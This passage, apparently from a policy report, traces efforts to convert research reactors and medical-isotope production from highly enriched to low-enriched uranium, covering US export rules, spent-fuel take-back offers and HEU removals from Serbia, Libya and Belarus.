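Since the successful foil test of 2025, Framatome has made the first two plates at FRM-II's final dimensions, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026). The plates contain depleted uranium, so they test the manufacturing and will not go into the reactor. A test assembly with LEU foil is due to be irradiated in 2028. It must then cool and be examined, so results are unlikely before 2030. After that, the regulator has to approve the conversion.

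### Grenoble: a dispute about timing

The high-flux reactor at the Institut Laue-Langevin (ILL) in Grenoble runs at up to 58 megawatts on a single fuel element containing about 10 kg of HEU. At four cycles a year, it uses about 40 kg. Because the core is one element, the operator cannot convert it a few elements at a time, as BR2's operator can.

In 1998 the ILL promised the United States that it would convert "when it is technically and economically possible". In 2021 Kuperman argued that this condition had already been met. He cited a 2020 study by the ILL and Argonne, which found that commercially available silicide "would certainly be suitable at RHF operating conditions" (RHF is the reactor's French abbreviation). But silicide would require changing the core's geometry, whereas the denser uranium-molybdenum grains, still in development, would not.

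Kuperman was right about the fuel, since the ILL has now chosen silicide. But he was too optimistic in seeing no obstacle to an immediate switch, because the fuel still needed high-power tests and a production trial.

In 2016 the NRC expected the Grenoble reactor to convert in 2027 or 2028. When Kuperman asked for an updated date in 2021, the Department of Energy refused to give one, calling it proprietary or sensitive. The production trial is still unfinished, so 2028 now looks optimistic. For each year of delay, the reactor needs up to 40 kg more weapon-grade uranium for fuel, which is more than the IAEA's significant quantity.

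### The American reactors

HFIR at Oak Ridge has 540 curved fuel plates in two rings around a central space for samples. The core contains about 9.4 kg of uranium-235 and lasts 23 to 26 days at 85 megawatts. Oak Ridge gave up on foil in 2019 because so many plates might fail inspection that the fuel would be unaffordable (Sizemore, Burg and colleagues, 2023, *Fuel Conversion Efforts at the High Flux Isotope Reactor*).

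The LEU design would run at 95 megawatts to match HFIR's current performance at 85, according to the Oak Ridge report *HFIR LEU High Density Silicide Dispersion Optimized Design Steady-State Heat Transfer Analyses*. At 85 megawatts, its performance would therefore be roughly a tenth lower.

Sizemore and colleagues found larger safety margins in accidents where the chain reaction suddenly speeds up, because uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons as it heats up and so slows the reaction. The margins were smaller in cooling accidents, because the core produces more heat at the higher power. The researchers judged the designs acceptable, and calculations indicated that HFIR could still make the nine isotopes examined, including lutetium-177 and actinium-227. In 2023 the project was in the first of five phases, and the main irradiation tests were still to come.

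The other four reactors, ATR, NBSR and those at MIT and the University of Missouri, are waiting for foil fuel. The National Academies reported in 2016 that, according to the available analyses, the American reactors could carry out all their missions with foil. Funding may be a larger obstacle than neutron flux. The Department of Energy's *DOE FY 2027 Volume 1 NNSA Overview* proposes a 19% cut, from $328 million to $266 million, in the budget of the office that runs conversion and other programmes. Congress may decide otherwise, as it did for 2026.

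### IGR: uranium in graphite

Kazakhstan's IGR, also at Kurchatov, produces short, intense bursts of neutrons, and its uranium is spread through graphite blocks instead of packed into plates. To convert the reactor, engineers have to get several times as much uranium into the graphite without degrading the bursts.

The National Nuclear Center of Kazakhstan's *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program* (2026) reports that the centre has made trial fuel assemblies and full-size graphite blocks with LEU. In January 2026 its staff met American officials and engineers to discuss industrial production at the Ulba plant. They also planned further calculations of how small deviations from the fuel specification would affect the reactor's performance. The update gives no predicted performance loss or conversion date.

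### How far to trust the predictions

The predictions for BR2, FRM-II and HFIR are close to one another and to the simple estimate from uranium-235, but they are not fully independent. Jeremy Licht, who manages Argonne's reactor methods group, worked on BR2's conversion and co-wrote the FRM-II study.

Sizemore and colleagues report that three computer codes agreed closely on how HFIR's fuel would burn. That makes a programming error less likely, but codes can share a mistake in the underlying nuclear data. Engineers check for this by comparing their calculations with measurements from critical assemblies. Oak Ridge considered 3,690 such experiments, but only about 200 looked similar enough to help validate the LEU core.

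Direct measurements of fuel behaviour, from PARR-1 and from BR2's LEU test elements, agree well with expectations. The predicted loss of flux has not yet been tested in a high-performance reactor, and the first test will probably be at BR2.

### What a tenth of the flux is worth

Most beam experiments are still possible with 10% fewer neutrons, but they take about 11% longer, so the reactor can run fewer of them each year. At Grenoble, which has more than 40 instruments, a loss of that size would be like closing four. The experiments most at risk are those with tiny samples or very weak signals, which are already at the limit of what is feasible.

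Lower flux would cut production of some isotopes more than others. The National Academies note that when a nucleus must capture several neutrons in succession, output depends on a higher power of the flux. If output varied with the fourth power, a 10% loss of flux would cut it by about a third. This is the operators' best argument against accepting even a small loss, and it gives HFIR, the only reactor outside Russia that makes californium-252, good reason to insist on 95 megawatts.

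Operators also worry about shutting down to convert. FRM II's *Objectives of the conversion* says that a shutdown is unavoidable in any conversion and sets back research. The Kyoto assembly has lost more than four years of operation, although NNSA does not say how much of that was due to the new fuel. A long shutdown at BR2 would affect patients, because the reactor makes about a quarter of the world's molybdenum-99, which decays too quickly to stockpile.

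Supporters of conversion reply that engineers can recover most of the loss. HFIR and BR2 can run at higher power, and better instruments can make better use of neutrons in beam experiments. FRM-II's operators plan no increase in power, and better instruments don't help with samples irradiated inside a core, but the operators estimate that FRM-II would remain a high-flux source. A loss of 10% or less seems acceptable to end the use of up to 40 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, provided that the new fuel proves reliable.

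Another option is to design new reactors to use LEU. The National Academies thought this would probably be easier than developing new fuels to fit old cores, though nobody had done a rigorous design study. The American reactors awaiting LEU fuel will be 58 to 69 years old when it is due, so part of the money spent on converting them may buy only a few years of use. Accelerators can replace reactors for many beam experiments, but not for making californium-252 or testing full-size fuel elements.

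France's Jules Horowitz reactor shows the risk of designing for a fuel that does not exist yet. Its designers counted on a very dense LEU fuel, which was late. The plan in 2016 was to start with two years of tests on ordinary LEU and then probably use HEU for full-power operation. A new reactor designed for silicide fuel, which already exists, would avoid that risk. The National Academies thought such a reactor might be able to do all the current work, but this had not been established.

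## Policy comparisons: what persuaded owners to convert

An owner who converts a reactor spends money and time and may get fewer neutrons, while everyone else shares the benefit of a lower risk of nuclear theft. Most owners therefore needed persuading. Between 1986 and 1996 the United States ordered its own licensed reactors to convert if the government paid, wrote conditions for HEU exports into law, and renewed a lapsed offer to take back spent fuel. Each change altered owners' incentives at a known date, so what owners did next gives some idea of which policies work. The comparisons are rough, because LEU fuel was improving in the same years and the policies overlapped.

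### Federal money for American reactors

In 1986 the NRC required the research reactors it licensed, most of them at universities, to convert to LEU once suitable fuel existed and the federal government paid for the change. The commission wanted to set "a strong, resolute and sensible example" for foreign operators, according to Kuperman. The State Department had reportedly expected domestic conversions to have only marginal influence abroad. The example was also incomplete because the rule did not cover the Department of Energy's reactors.

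Conversions depended on funding. Von Hippel reports that eleven university reactors had converted under the rule by early 2004, at a cost of $0.4–1.6 million each. Another eight American reactors could have used existing LEU fuel but still ran on HEU because the Department of Energy had not provided the funds. At the same unit cost, converting all eight would have cost only $3–13 million.

These eight reactors had powers of about 1 megawatt or less and cores that last many years. Their owners did not need to buy fuel, and converting meant discarding a core that still worked.

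The conversion programme got more money after the attacks of September 2001. In a 2010 paper on medical isotope production, Parrish Staples, an NNSA official, reported that nine American reactors had converted since October 2004, compared with eleven in the previous 18 years. Staples wrote that every American reactor able to use existing fuel had now converted. New fuel cannot explain the faster pace, but greater fear of terrorism may have made owners more willing to convert, as well as making Congress more willing to fund the programme.

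Staples's claim had at least one exception. The National Academies describe a General Electric reactor that could convert with existing fuel, and political support and money were available. But the company and the Department of Energy were in a legal dispute, and for years the conversion office could not pay the operators to discuss a plan.

### Three tests for an export licence

As late as 2004, the United States had a policy of not paying to convert foreign reactors that used American HEU. But owners of powerful reactors needed new fuel regularly, and the United States could press them to convert by refusing to sell it.

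The government used this leverage well before Congress wrote detailed rules. In 1977 the Carter administration announced that the president would have to approve any supply of more than 15 kg of HEU. A 1986 law told the president to keep international shipments of weapon-grade uranium to a minimum. In an account Kuperman quotes, the executive branch said it complied by supplying only countries that cooperated closely with RERTR, and only reactors that could not yet convert or needed HEU during conversion.

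In 1992 Congress made such conditions binding through the Schumer amendment, named after Representative Charles Schumer, for whom Kuperman then worked. As set out in the U.S. Code's *Further restrictions on exports*, the NRC may license HEU as fuel or targets for a research or test reactor only if:

1. no LEU fuel or target can be used in that reactor;
2. the recipient has promised to switch to LEU as soon as a suitable fuel or target exists; and
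3. the US government is actively developing one for that reactor.

Under the first test, once RERTR has qualified an LEU fuel for a reactor, the owner cannot keep buying HEU just because LEU performs slightly worse. The law counts only fuel enriched below 20% as an alternative, so the availability of 45% fuel would not block a sale of 93% fuel. The tests therefore give owners no reason to convert first to 45% fuel, the interim step that the National Academies proposed in 2016.

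The second test applies to owners who have no suitable fuel yet. A promise to convert, like the one the Institut Laue-Langevin made for its Grenoble reactor, is easy to make because it sets no date.

The third test places a requirement on the US government. If the government stopped developing LEU fuel, the NRC would have to refuse HEU even to owners who had promised to convert, so those owners had a reason to want RERTR to survive. The programme needed such support. Energy Secretary James Edwards's initial request for the 1982 budget reportedly included no money for it, and in 1988 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was by then responsible for its budget, decided to phase it out by 1991. Work on denser fuels stopped around 1990. The third test may have helped to revive that work in 1996, though the Clinton administration was by then paying more attention to HEU generally.

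Most of the decline in US HEU exports came before the amendment, as owners converted or closed reactors under the earlier, less formal conditions. Annual exports fell from nearly 700 kg in 1978 to about 160 kg by 1990. The United States exported no HEU in 1995 and 1996.

The amendment's effect is easier to see in individual licence applications, which are public. Outsiders can read them and argue that they fail the tests. Kuperman lists three such cases:

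- In 2001 an applicant suspended a request for European reactor fuel after Kuperman wrote a petition against it for the Nuclear Control Institute, an American advocacy group.
- In 2015 another applicant withdrew a request after he petitioned again.
- In 2016 the NRC cut an export of HEU for isotope targets by nearly half after he and more than two dozen other specialists wrote to object.

The applicants and the commission may have had other reasons, and Kuperman has an interest in showing that his law works. But from 1992 critics could argue that such exports were illegal, not just unwise.

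### The lapse and return of the take-back offer

Owners also have to get rid of spent fuel, which fills their storage ponds and becomes a problem for whoever runs the site after the reactor closes. In 1968 the United States formally guaranteed foreign operators that it would take back American-supplied fuel, reportedly in part because it wanted the remaining HEU for weapons. The guarantee expired in 1988 for HEU fuel and in 1992 for LEU fuel, because the Department of Energy had not finished the environmental study needed to renew it.

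The lapse gave owners a reason not to convert. An owner using the older HEU fuels could pay a European plant to reprocess them, but the French company that did much of this work was reluctant to take silicide, the main new LEU fuel. Converting could therefore leave an owner with spent fuel that no one would accept. Kuperman and Paul Leventhal, of the Nuclear Control Institute, warned RERTR's annual meeting in 1995 that ending the guarantee would penalise owners for converting.

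The Department of Energy's *Clinton Administration Reduces Trade in Bomb-Grade Nuclear Materials* announced a new offer in May 1996. Reactors in 41 countries could return about 20 tonnes of spent fuel, including about 5 tonnes of HEU. The offer covered fuel already in storage and any discharged in the next ten years, with three more years for cooling and shipping. The United States would pay the full cost for developing countries and charge richer ones a fee. It expected to spend $1 billion over the life of the programme.

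According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, operators had to commit to converting before the United States would take their spent fuel. The offer's time limit added pressure, because owners still using HEU after 2006 would have to send that fuel elsewhere. But in 2005 the Department of Energy extended the deadline by ten years, which gave owners less reason to expect that the next one would be enforced.

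The new take-back offer had little visible effect on the number of conversions. Von Hippel reports that by 1995, before the offer, 20 of the 38 larger foreign reactors supplied with American HEU were at some stage of conversion. By the end of 2003, RERTR had completed 20 foreign conversions. If these were mostly the same reactors, the offer helped owners finish conversions they had already started but persuaded few others to begin. However, many of the remaining owners had no suitable fuel, which no take-back offer could have changed. The 1995 figure also suggests that the earlier lapse in take-back had not stopped conversion, although it may have slowed it.

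### Pressure, persuasion or better fuel?

The fullest explanation of why owners converted is Kuperman's 2016 book chapter, *Nuclear Nonproliferation via Coercion and Consensus*. He argues that much of the apparent cooperation was coercion, because owners who needed American fuel had to convert to keep getting it. He presented an earlier version at a workshop that Knopf summarises in *Multilateral Cooperation on Nonproliferation* (2012).

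Consensus among reactor engineers also helped persuade owners to convert. Some operators became convinced that HEU was too dangerous to keep using. Others changed their minds after American scientists worked with the IAEA on studies showing that conversion would neither degrade their reactors nor cost too much. Information alone may have been enough for some, since they later said they had originally chosen HEU without considering any other fuel.

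Fairness also mattered to owners. Leventhal and Kuperman argued in 1995 that owners accepted the costs of conversion because their competitors would have to bear them too. This depended on every reactor that could convert doing so, and on nobody building a new HEU reactor. Germany's plan for FRM-II threatened the second condition. Knopf wrote that only one new HEU reactor had been built since 1978, which would be good evidence of a norm, but that count leaves out the miniature reactors that China exported. The claim is closer to the truth for large reactors outside the nuclear-weapon states.

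A simpler explanation is that owners converted when engineers gave them a fuel that worked. This fits the timing well, because most large foreign reactors could convert only after silicide fuel became available in the late 1980s. If the availability of fuel were the only factor, owners with the same access to it should have behaved alike, whatever pressure or help they received.

| Reactors | Suitable LEU fuel | Pressure or help | Result |
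|---|---|---|---|
| American university reactors with federal funds | Available | Legal duty, costs paid | 11 converted by 2004 |
| Other small American reactors | Available | No federal funds | 8 still on HEU in 2004 |
| Large foreign reactors using American HEU | Available for most by about 1990 | Risk of losing fuel supply | 20 of 38 converting by 1995 |
| Small foreign reactors with lifetime cores | Probably available for many | No need for new fuel, no American money | 13 with no plans to convert in 2004 |
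| High-performance reactors in the United States and western Europe | Not available | Export conditions or government promises | None of 8 converted by 2026 |

Pressure on owners achieved little at the eight high-performance reactors because they had no suitable replacement fuel. Even where such a fuel existed, as it did for the small American reactors, it led to few conversions without money to pay for them. Both explanations are therefore partly right, and they differ mainly on what else an owner needed once the fuel existed.

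The contrast between large and small foreign reactors exaggerates the effect of coercion, so it supports Kuperman less than it seems to. The owner of a large reactor buys fuel every year anyway and can switch to LEU with the next order, whereas the owner of a small one would have to replace a core that might last for decades. Even with no threat from Washington, the owner of the large reactor would be more likely to convert.

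Iran and Pakistan are better evidence that losing HEU helps persuade owners to convert. Both lost their American supply for reasons unrelated to conversion. Both then switched to LEU after other countries offered it, which didn't require them to agree with RERTR's aims.

The conversion of South Africa's SAFARI-1 is harder to explain by coercion, because South Africa had its own HEU. In 1995, years after silicide fuel had become available, the operators of SAFARI-1 and the similar Dutch reactor at Petten were still refusing to convert. Both reactors converted within the next 15 years. A former American official recalled that the South Africans would not have cooperated until they knew that Petten was converting. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the argument about competitors, since both reactors irradiated targets for medical isotopes.

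### Russia as another supplier

Knopf concludes that American coercion can work when Washington has leverage and other countries see its goal as legitimate. Russia weakened that leverage in the 1990s when it began selling HEU to western Europe. Von Hippel noted in 2004 that Russia attached no conditions like Schumer's to its exports and had become an alternative supplier to the last few West European reactors that used HEU. FRM-II was one of the reactors that benefited.

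Russian uranium could also reach companies that the United States was trying to cut off. According to Kuperman, Russia sent the French manufacturer CERCA a multi-year supply in the late 1990s to make fuel for the Grenoble reactor, but CERCA used about 70 kg of it for isotope targets. The targets went to the Belgian Institut National des Radioéléments (IRE) and to Mallinckrodt, which produced isotopes in the Netherlands. Neither could get American HEU at the time because both had refused to convert.

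Part of Kuperman's evidence is an American licence application. The Grenoble operator asked for 116 kg of HEU in December 2010 and raised the request to 186 kg in October 2011, an increase of exactly 70 kg. Kuperman says that no other explanation for the increase has been reported. The match is suggestive, but Kuperman opposes these exports, and the operator could have had other reasons to want almost two more years of fuel.

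If he is right, Russian uranium had kept two holdouts running, and the United States was later asked to replace it. Supplier conditions would have worked better if both suppliers had imposed them. Still, Russian supply did not end American influence. In 1998, around the time it was getting Russian HEU, the Grenoble operator promised Washington that it would convert, and it later returned to the United States for more HEU.

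### Why isotope producers used HEU

Hospitals use technetium-99m in about 80% of diagnostic procedures in nuclear medicine. A doctor injects a compound containing it, and a camera outside the body detects its gamma rays to show, for example, how well blood reaches the heart. Technetium-99m has a half-life of only six hours, so hospitals get it from molybdenum-99, which decays into it with a half-life of 2.7 days. Molybdenum-99 loses about five-sixths of its activity in a week, so producers have to make it continuously.

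A producer puts a uranium target into a reactor for several days. Some of the uranium-235 splits, and a small share of the fragments are molybdenum-99. Workers then dissolve the target and extract the molybdenum-99. Because the irradiation is short, most of the uranium-235 remains in the waste, and the uranium there can still be close to weapon grade.

An LEU target, like an LEU fuel plate, needs nearly five times as much uranium as an HEU one, so the chemical plant has to handle more uranium and waste from each batch. But a target does not have to withstand months at high power, so engineers avoided most of the problems that delayed uranium-molybdenum fuel. Von Hippel called converting targets to LEU technically straightforward in 2004, when three of the smaller producers were already doing it.

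Four companies dominated the market: Nordion in Canada, Mallinckrodt, IRE, and the Nuclear Energy Corporation of South Africa. All four resisted conversion, mainly because of the cost and the risk of interrupting production. American research had not helped them much, since RERTR's work on LEU targets stopped from 1990 to 1993 for lack of money.

### The 2005 exemption

The Schumer amendment covered targets as well as fuel, so producers who wanted American HEU had to promise to convert. In 2003 Nordion began to lobby Congress for an exemption, and Representative Richard Burr sponsored one. A coalition urged the Senate to reject this "dangerous provision", which it said would increase the risk of nuclear terrorism (Carnegie Endowment 2003). The exemption failed that year, but Congress passed a similar measure in 2005.

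Supporters said that easier exports were the only way to guarantee foreign producers a stable supply of uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hill Weakens Uranium Export Rules*. Schumer, by then a senator, replied that the change would put more weapon-grade uranium into circulation. Opponents also pointed out that the 1992 law already allowed exports to producers who were working on conversion, so only those who refused risked losing their supply.

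That risk also constrained the United States, which imported all its molybdenum-99. Cutting off uranium to a producer that refused to convert might have forced it to do so, but American patients would have gone without scans in the meantime. This made the threat less convincing, and producers probably knew it.

The 2005 law waived all three of Schumer's tests for isotope production in Canada, Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands. It still required the reactor that irradiated the targets to use LEU fuel or to have an agreement to convert when it could. Isotope producers no longer had to promise anything about their targets.

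Congress made one concession to opponents by ordering the National Academy of Sciences to study whether producers could manage without HEU. Under the standard Congress set, the exemption would end if LEU producers could reliably supply the American market with an average cost increase of less than 10%.

### How the producers gave up HEU

The study that the exemption required came out in January 2009. Staples reports that it found LEU targets suitable for large-scale production already existed and that the average extra cost would probably be below 10%. These findings made the main technical and economic arguments against conversion much weaker.

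Breakdowns and shutdowns at the main production sites caused severe shortages of medical isotopes in the two years before Staples wrote. Producers had easy access to American HEU throughout, but they depended on a few ageing reactors. The 2005 exemption could not protect patients from these shortages, so American politicians began to look for ways to produce the isotopes in the United States, which could be done without HEU.

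A 2009 bill joined the two aims. It proposed to:

- support American production of molybdenum-99 without HEU;
- lease LEU to American producers and take responsibility for disposing of some of the resulting waste; and
- end HEU exports for medical isotopes after 7 to 13 years.

NNSA was already sharing the costs of new production with private companies, which had to pay at least half. It was also offering its technical work to any producer in the world. Congress passed a version of the bill in 2012 as the American Medical Isotopes Production Act.

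The Act offered isotope producers money and help with waste, and threatened to cut off their HEU, much as earlier policies had done with reactor owners. The threat was more believable than before because it came with years of notice, which gave producers time to change their plants and the government time to find other suppliers if they did not.

In September 2009 the UN Security Council called on states to minimise civilian use of HEU, including in isotope production, where technically and economically feasible. Argentina was by then supplying Brazil with isotopes made from LEU and exporting the technology to Egypt and Australia. Kuperman (2013), in *Nuclear Terrorism and Global Security*, included Argentina and South Africa among the success stories.

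At a symposium in 2012, governments committed to finish converting the major producers by 2015, but they missed that date by years. Canada's production ended in 2016, when the old reactor at Chalk River stopped making the isotope without having switched to LEU. In December 2021 the US government determined that the world was producing enough of the isotope without HEU to supply American patients, which brought the Act's export ban into force.

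NTI's *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026) reports that all the major producers have converted. The industry used 40–50 kg of HEU a year at the turn of the century and now uses none. At 93% enrichment, that annual use was equivalent to about one and a half to two of the IAEA's significant quantities.

The export deadline, the financial help and the international commitments overlapped, so it is difficult to say which incentive mattered most. The availability of LEU targets cannot by itself explain when producers converted, because smaller producers were adopting them by 2004 but some of the large ones took more than a decade longer. Part of that delay was unavoidable, since a producer has to change its chemical plant and satisfy medical regulators while still delivering every week.

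The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project (2021), which Kuperman coordinates, called the achievement a model for phasing out other uses of HEU, sector by sector. The approach depended on a few companies that sold to the same large customer and could use targets that already worked. But the owners of the remaining high-performance reactors do not depend on selling a product to the United States, and most are still waiting for their fuel. The Grenoble reactor, one of these, can use up to 40 kg of HEU a year, about as much as the whole isotope industry once did.

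## Shipping records: how the fuel was taken back

Once an owner agrees to give up HEU, someone has to move it, often across several borders, to a country willing to take it. Governments usually announce the date, weight and route of a shipment after it has arrived safely. Delays and failed attempts mostly become public through leaked cables and interviews, so the official record makes removals look smoother than they were.

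### The steps of a removal

In June 2009 Romania flew 70 spent fuel assemblies, containing 23.7 kg of HEU, to Russia. Landers, Bolshinsky and colleagues (2010), in *Air Shipment of Highly Enriched Uranium Spent Nuclear Fuel*, describe the operation in unusual detail. With what is known of other shipments, their account gives the usual order of work:

1. The governments agree on who will own the fuel, who will pay, and who will be liable if it leaks on the way.
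2. Engineers visit the site to inspect the fuel, the crane and the paperwork, and to check that a shipping cask will fit.
3. Regulators in the sending and receiving countries license the cask for that particular fuel and means of transport.
4. Countries along the route grant transit or overflight permits.
5. Operators load the fuel, technicians measure the radiation, and IAEA inspectors seal the casks.
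6. Guards escort the casks to a railway, port or airport, usually at night and on closed roads.
7. The receiving plant checks the delivery against the documents and stores the fuel until it can process it.

Licensing caused most of the delay in Romania. In early 2006 the Romanians chose a Russian cask licensed only for special railway wagons, and planned to send it through Ukraine. Later that year Sosny, a Russian engineering company, pointed out that new rules allowed such casks to travel by air if the radioactivity inside stayed below a set limit. Nobody had issued a licence on that basis before. Russian reviewers asked for calculations of a crash at 90 metres a second, a test that the rules require only for a stronger type of cask, which did not yet exist. The plane carrying the fuel took off about two and a half years after Sosny's suggestion.

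The second flight was much easier to arrange. Libya used the same containers and nearly the same procedures, and its fuel was ready to leave five months after Romania's.

Flying also avoids a long journey by land and sea. Hungary's shipment of more than 154 kg took a month by truck, rail and ship, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Details Secret Nuclear Shipment to Mayak*. The ship had to sail around western Europe to Murmansk because it was then the only port Russia had cleared for nuclear material.

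### Returns to the United States

Under the American take-back offer of 1996, the Department of Energy expected 150–300 sea shipments through a naval port near Charleston, South Carolina, over 13 years, with up to eight casks on each ship. About 19 of the 20 tonnes of spent fuel would go to the nearby Savannah River Site. The rest, from TRIGA reactors, would go to Idaho, whose agreement with the department capped the number of shipments before 2000.

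About 5.2 tonnes of HEU qualified for return. Von Hippel reports that fuel originally containing about 1.1 tonnes had arrived by October 2003, more than halfway through the 13 years. In February 2004 the department's inspector general expected only about half of the 5.2 tonnes to arrive by 2009. That forecast was probably too high, since the NRC's 2014 report implies that about 1.5 tonnes came back between 1990 and 2012, even though the department had by then extended the offer by ten years. Much of the rest went to the French reprocessing plant or stayed in Canada, so the low return figure does not mean that the HEU remained at the reactors.

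Later totals combine several categories of material. *The NNSA Global Threat Reduction Initiative's Efforts* (Staples, 2010) puts removals at 2,531.6 kg out of a targeted 4,603.9 kg, with 17 countries cleared of HEU. These figures include Russian-origin fuel and what NNSA calls "gap" material, which neither the American nor the Russian programme covered. By May 2026 the total had passed 7,350 kg (NNSA, 2026), but this figure also includes plutonium and material that countries had disposed of without sending it back. American shipments have continued in recent years. In 2022 a joint team removed more than 30 kg of HEU from three sites in Japan (Nuclear News, *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor*, 2026).

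### Returns to Russia

The Russian route opened later. Apart from Iraq's fuel, no spent HEU fuel went back to Russia from Soviet-designed reactors abroad between 1988 and early 2004. Fresh fuel was easier to return, and by June 2004 Serbia, Romania, Bulgaria and Libya had sent back about 95 kg of it.

Shipments then sped up. Landers and colleagues give a total of 1,339 kg by May 2010. *Uzbekistan Now Highly Enriched Uranium-Free*, in Occupational Health & Safety, cites IAEA figures of nearly 2,160 kg by September 2015, in 61 shipments from 14 countries, ten of which had no HEU fuel left. The last of these shipments was the first to carry irradiated liquid fuel, which came from a small reactor in Tashkent that had been used to test semiconductors.

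The programme needed American money and Russian processing plants, and cooperation between the two governments has since broken down. Belarus and Kazakhstan still have Soviet-supplied HEU, including the uranium in the graphite of Kazakhstan's IGR reactor. Von Hippel listed 16 countries in the programme, so at least two had apparently returned nothing by 2015. Instead of returning the fuel, owners could send it to a third country, as Georgia did in 1998, when the United States flew about 4 kg to Britain. Those with a suitable plant could dilute fresh HEU at home.

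### Vinča, 2002: a private donor closes the deal

The Vinča Institute, outside Belgrade, had 48.4 kg of fresh uranium enriched to 80%, left over after its main reactor closed in 1984. It contained about 39 kg of uranium-235, one and a half of the IAEA's significant quantities. The uranium was in 5,046 small pieces, mostly aluminium, weighing about 800 kg in total. A thief would have had to steal most of them and then extract the uranium, which is laborious but not chemically difficult. *Project Vinca* (Bleek, 2003) reconstructs the uranium's removal from interviews with officials.

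American officials had known about the uranium at Vinča since the mid-1990s. They had brought almost 600 kg of HEU from Kazakhstan to the United States in 1994. That operation and the one in Georgia caused so much political trouble that the officials did not want to ask either receiving country to take more. Russia replied that it had no law allowing it to accept the fuel. Washington was also reluctant to give the Yugoslav leader, Slobodan Milošević, a bargaining chip. One official told the nonproliferation expert William Potter that he "must be smoking something strong" when Potter urged officials to raise Vinča in the Kosovo peace talks.

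Milošević lost power in October 2000. The following spring Debra Cagan, a State Department official, separated Vinča from the slow negotiations over all Soviet-supplied fuel. She used a departmental fund that could legally be spent despite sanctions and other restrictions, and kept the Department of Energy largely out of the planning. The fund's review panel approved the project in June 2001, and the fuel left 14 months later. Energy Department officials declined to talk to Bleek, so his explanation of why this approach worked comes mainly from the people who chose it.

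The United States paid $700,000 for the fuel, about $14,500 a kilogram, and $20,000 for transport. To avoid setting a precedent for buying HEU, officials described the money in the contract as packaging and removal expenses. The United States paid Russia another $1.3 million to extract the uranium and blend it down, nearly twice the uranium's supposed value.

But Serbia would not give up the fresh fuel without help with its deteriorating spent fuel. Laura Holgate of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) told the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that Congress usually barred the government from spending nonproliferation money on projects that looked environmental. The State Department therefore asked NTI for help, and NTI promised $5 million. Holgate remembered the decision taking five days, while Sam Nunn, NTI's chief executive, later said it took 24 hours. Some State Department officials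 told Bleek afterwards that the government could have paid, so the legal obstacle may have been less firm than it seemed.

Workers loaded the fuel onto a truck on the afternoon of 21 August 2002. Guards then kept the scientists and technicians in a nearby building for about 12 hours, and did not let them contact anyone, until the convoy left before dawn. A plane took the fuel to Dimitrovgrad in Russia. The Arms Control Association's *International Operation Removes Uranium From Serbia* gives the State Department's contribution as roughly $2 million, which matches Bleek's itemised payments. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported nearly $3 million, perhaps because it counted money from outside the fund.

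### Vinča, 2010: the harder half

The spent fuel took eight more years to remove. Most of the roughly 8,000 pieces were LEU. The 1,364 HEU pieces had contained 13.1 kg of uranium when new. An IAEA official described the first presentation on the spent fuel's condition, in 1995, as "a horror story".

Contractors had to repackage all the fuel before it could leave Vinča, in Serbia. Trucks carried it out at 2:30 a.m. on 19 November 2010 on closed roads, with thousands of Serbian security personnel guarding the route. According to the IAEA's *Massive Operation Safely Secures Serbian Nuclear Fuel in Russia*, the fuel then went by train through Hungary to the Slovenian port of Koper, by ship to Murmansk, and by train again to the Mayak reprocessing plant in the Urals, where it arrived on 22 December.

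The contract with Russia cost $25 million. Serbia paid $11 million, the United States $7 million, Russia $3 million, the IAEA $2.9 million, the Czech Republic $1 million and NTI $0.1 million, according to the trade publication NS Energy. The IAEA put spending on the whole Vinča project at about $55 million by then. NTI's $5 million was a small part of this, but without it Serbia might not have released the fresh fuel in 2002.

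### Libya, 2009: seven casks on hold

Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 and sent fresh reactor fuel to Russia in March 2004. Its last HEU was 5.2 kg in spent fuel at Tajoura, near Tripoli. By November 2009 Libya had signed agreements with the United States and Russia, workers had loaded the fuel into seven five-ton casks, and a Russian cargo plane was due.

On 20 November Libyan officials ordered the work to stop. The plane came anyway on 23 November, after a delay, and left empty two days later. U.S. Embassy Tripoli's *Cablegate* (2009), a secret cable that WikiLeaks later obtained, records the alarm this caused. American experts had seen only one armed guard at the site. The seals on the casks were suitable for transport but not storage, and nobody had equipment to put the fuel back in the pond. Another flight could take a month to arrange, partly because Turkey, Greece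 and Libya would have to reissue permits.

The experts also warned that within three months the fuel could heat up enough to crack the casks. Russian officials feared that they would be liable for any leak. The heat warning is hard to assess, because spent fuel gives off less heat as it ages and the ambassador did not explain why the casks would keep getting hotter. The theft risk was modest, because the uranium-235 came to at most 4.2 kg, about a sixth of a significant quantity, and a thief would have needed heavy equipment to move it.

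Muammar Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told the ambassador that Libya was "fed up" with the slow improvement in relations. He wanted military equipment and compensation for the dismantled weapons facilities, and complained about how his father had been treated on a visit to New York. *Memos Reveal U.S.-Libya Standoff Over Uranium* (The Moscow Times, 2010) reports that Secretary of State Hillary Clinton telephoned the Libyan foreign minister on 3 December to affirm commitment to the relationship. Libya soon promised to release the fuel.

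By 6 December American visitors had found more guards at Tajoura and the loading crane disengaged, according to another cable, republished in Scoop's *Cablegate*. The plane left at 5:15 a.m. on 21 December. The U.S. Embassy in Tripoli reported that staff at the site still gave no reason for the halt or the reversal. Clinton's call probably caused the reversal, but the evidence is mostly the timing. Landers and colleagues described the shipment seven months later without mentioning the standoff.

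### Belarus: suspended since 2011

Belarus delayed the return of a much larger stock. It signed an agreement with Russia in October 2010 to return HEU in exchange for LEU, and about 85 kg left the country the following month. On 1 December, its foreign minister and US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton announced that Belarus would eliminate all its HEU. Golan-Vilella reported in *Belarus Agrees to Give Up HEU Stockpile* that the target was 2012. The United States offered technical and financial help, and South Korea offered an invitation to its nuclear security summit.

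The United States then imposed sanctions over President Alexander Lukashenko's crackdown on his opponents and his country's ties with Iran. On 19 August 2011 Belarus suspended the return of its HEU and said it would resume only when the sanctions ended. *Bringing Belarus Back to the Table* (Pomper, 2011) estimated the remaining fresh HEU at nearly 100 kg, including 40 kg enriched to 90%. That 40 kg alone contains 36 kg of uranium-235, much more than Libya's and Venezuela's last stocks combined.

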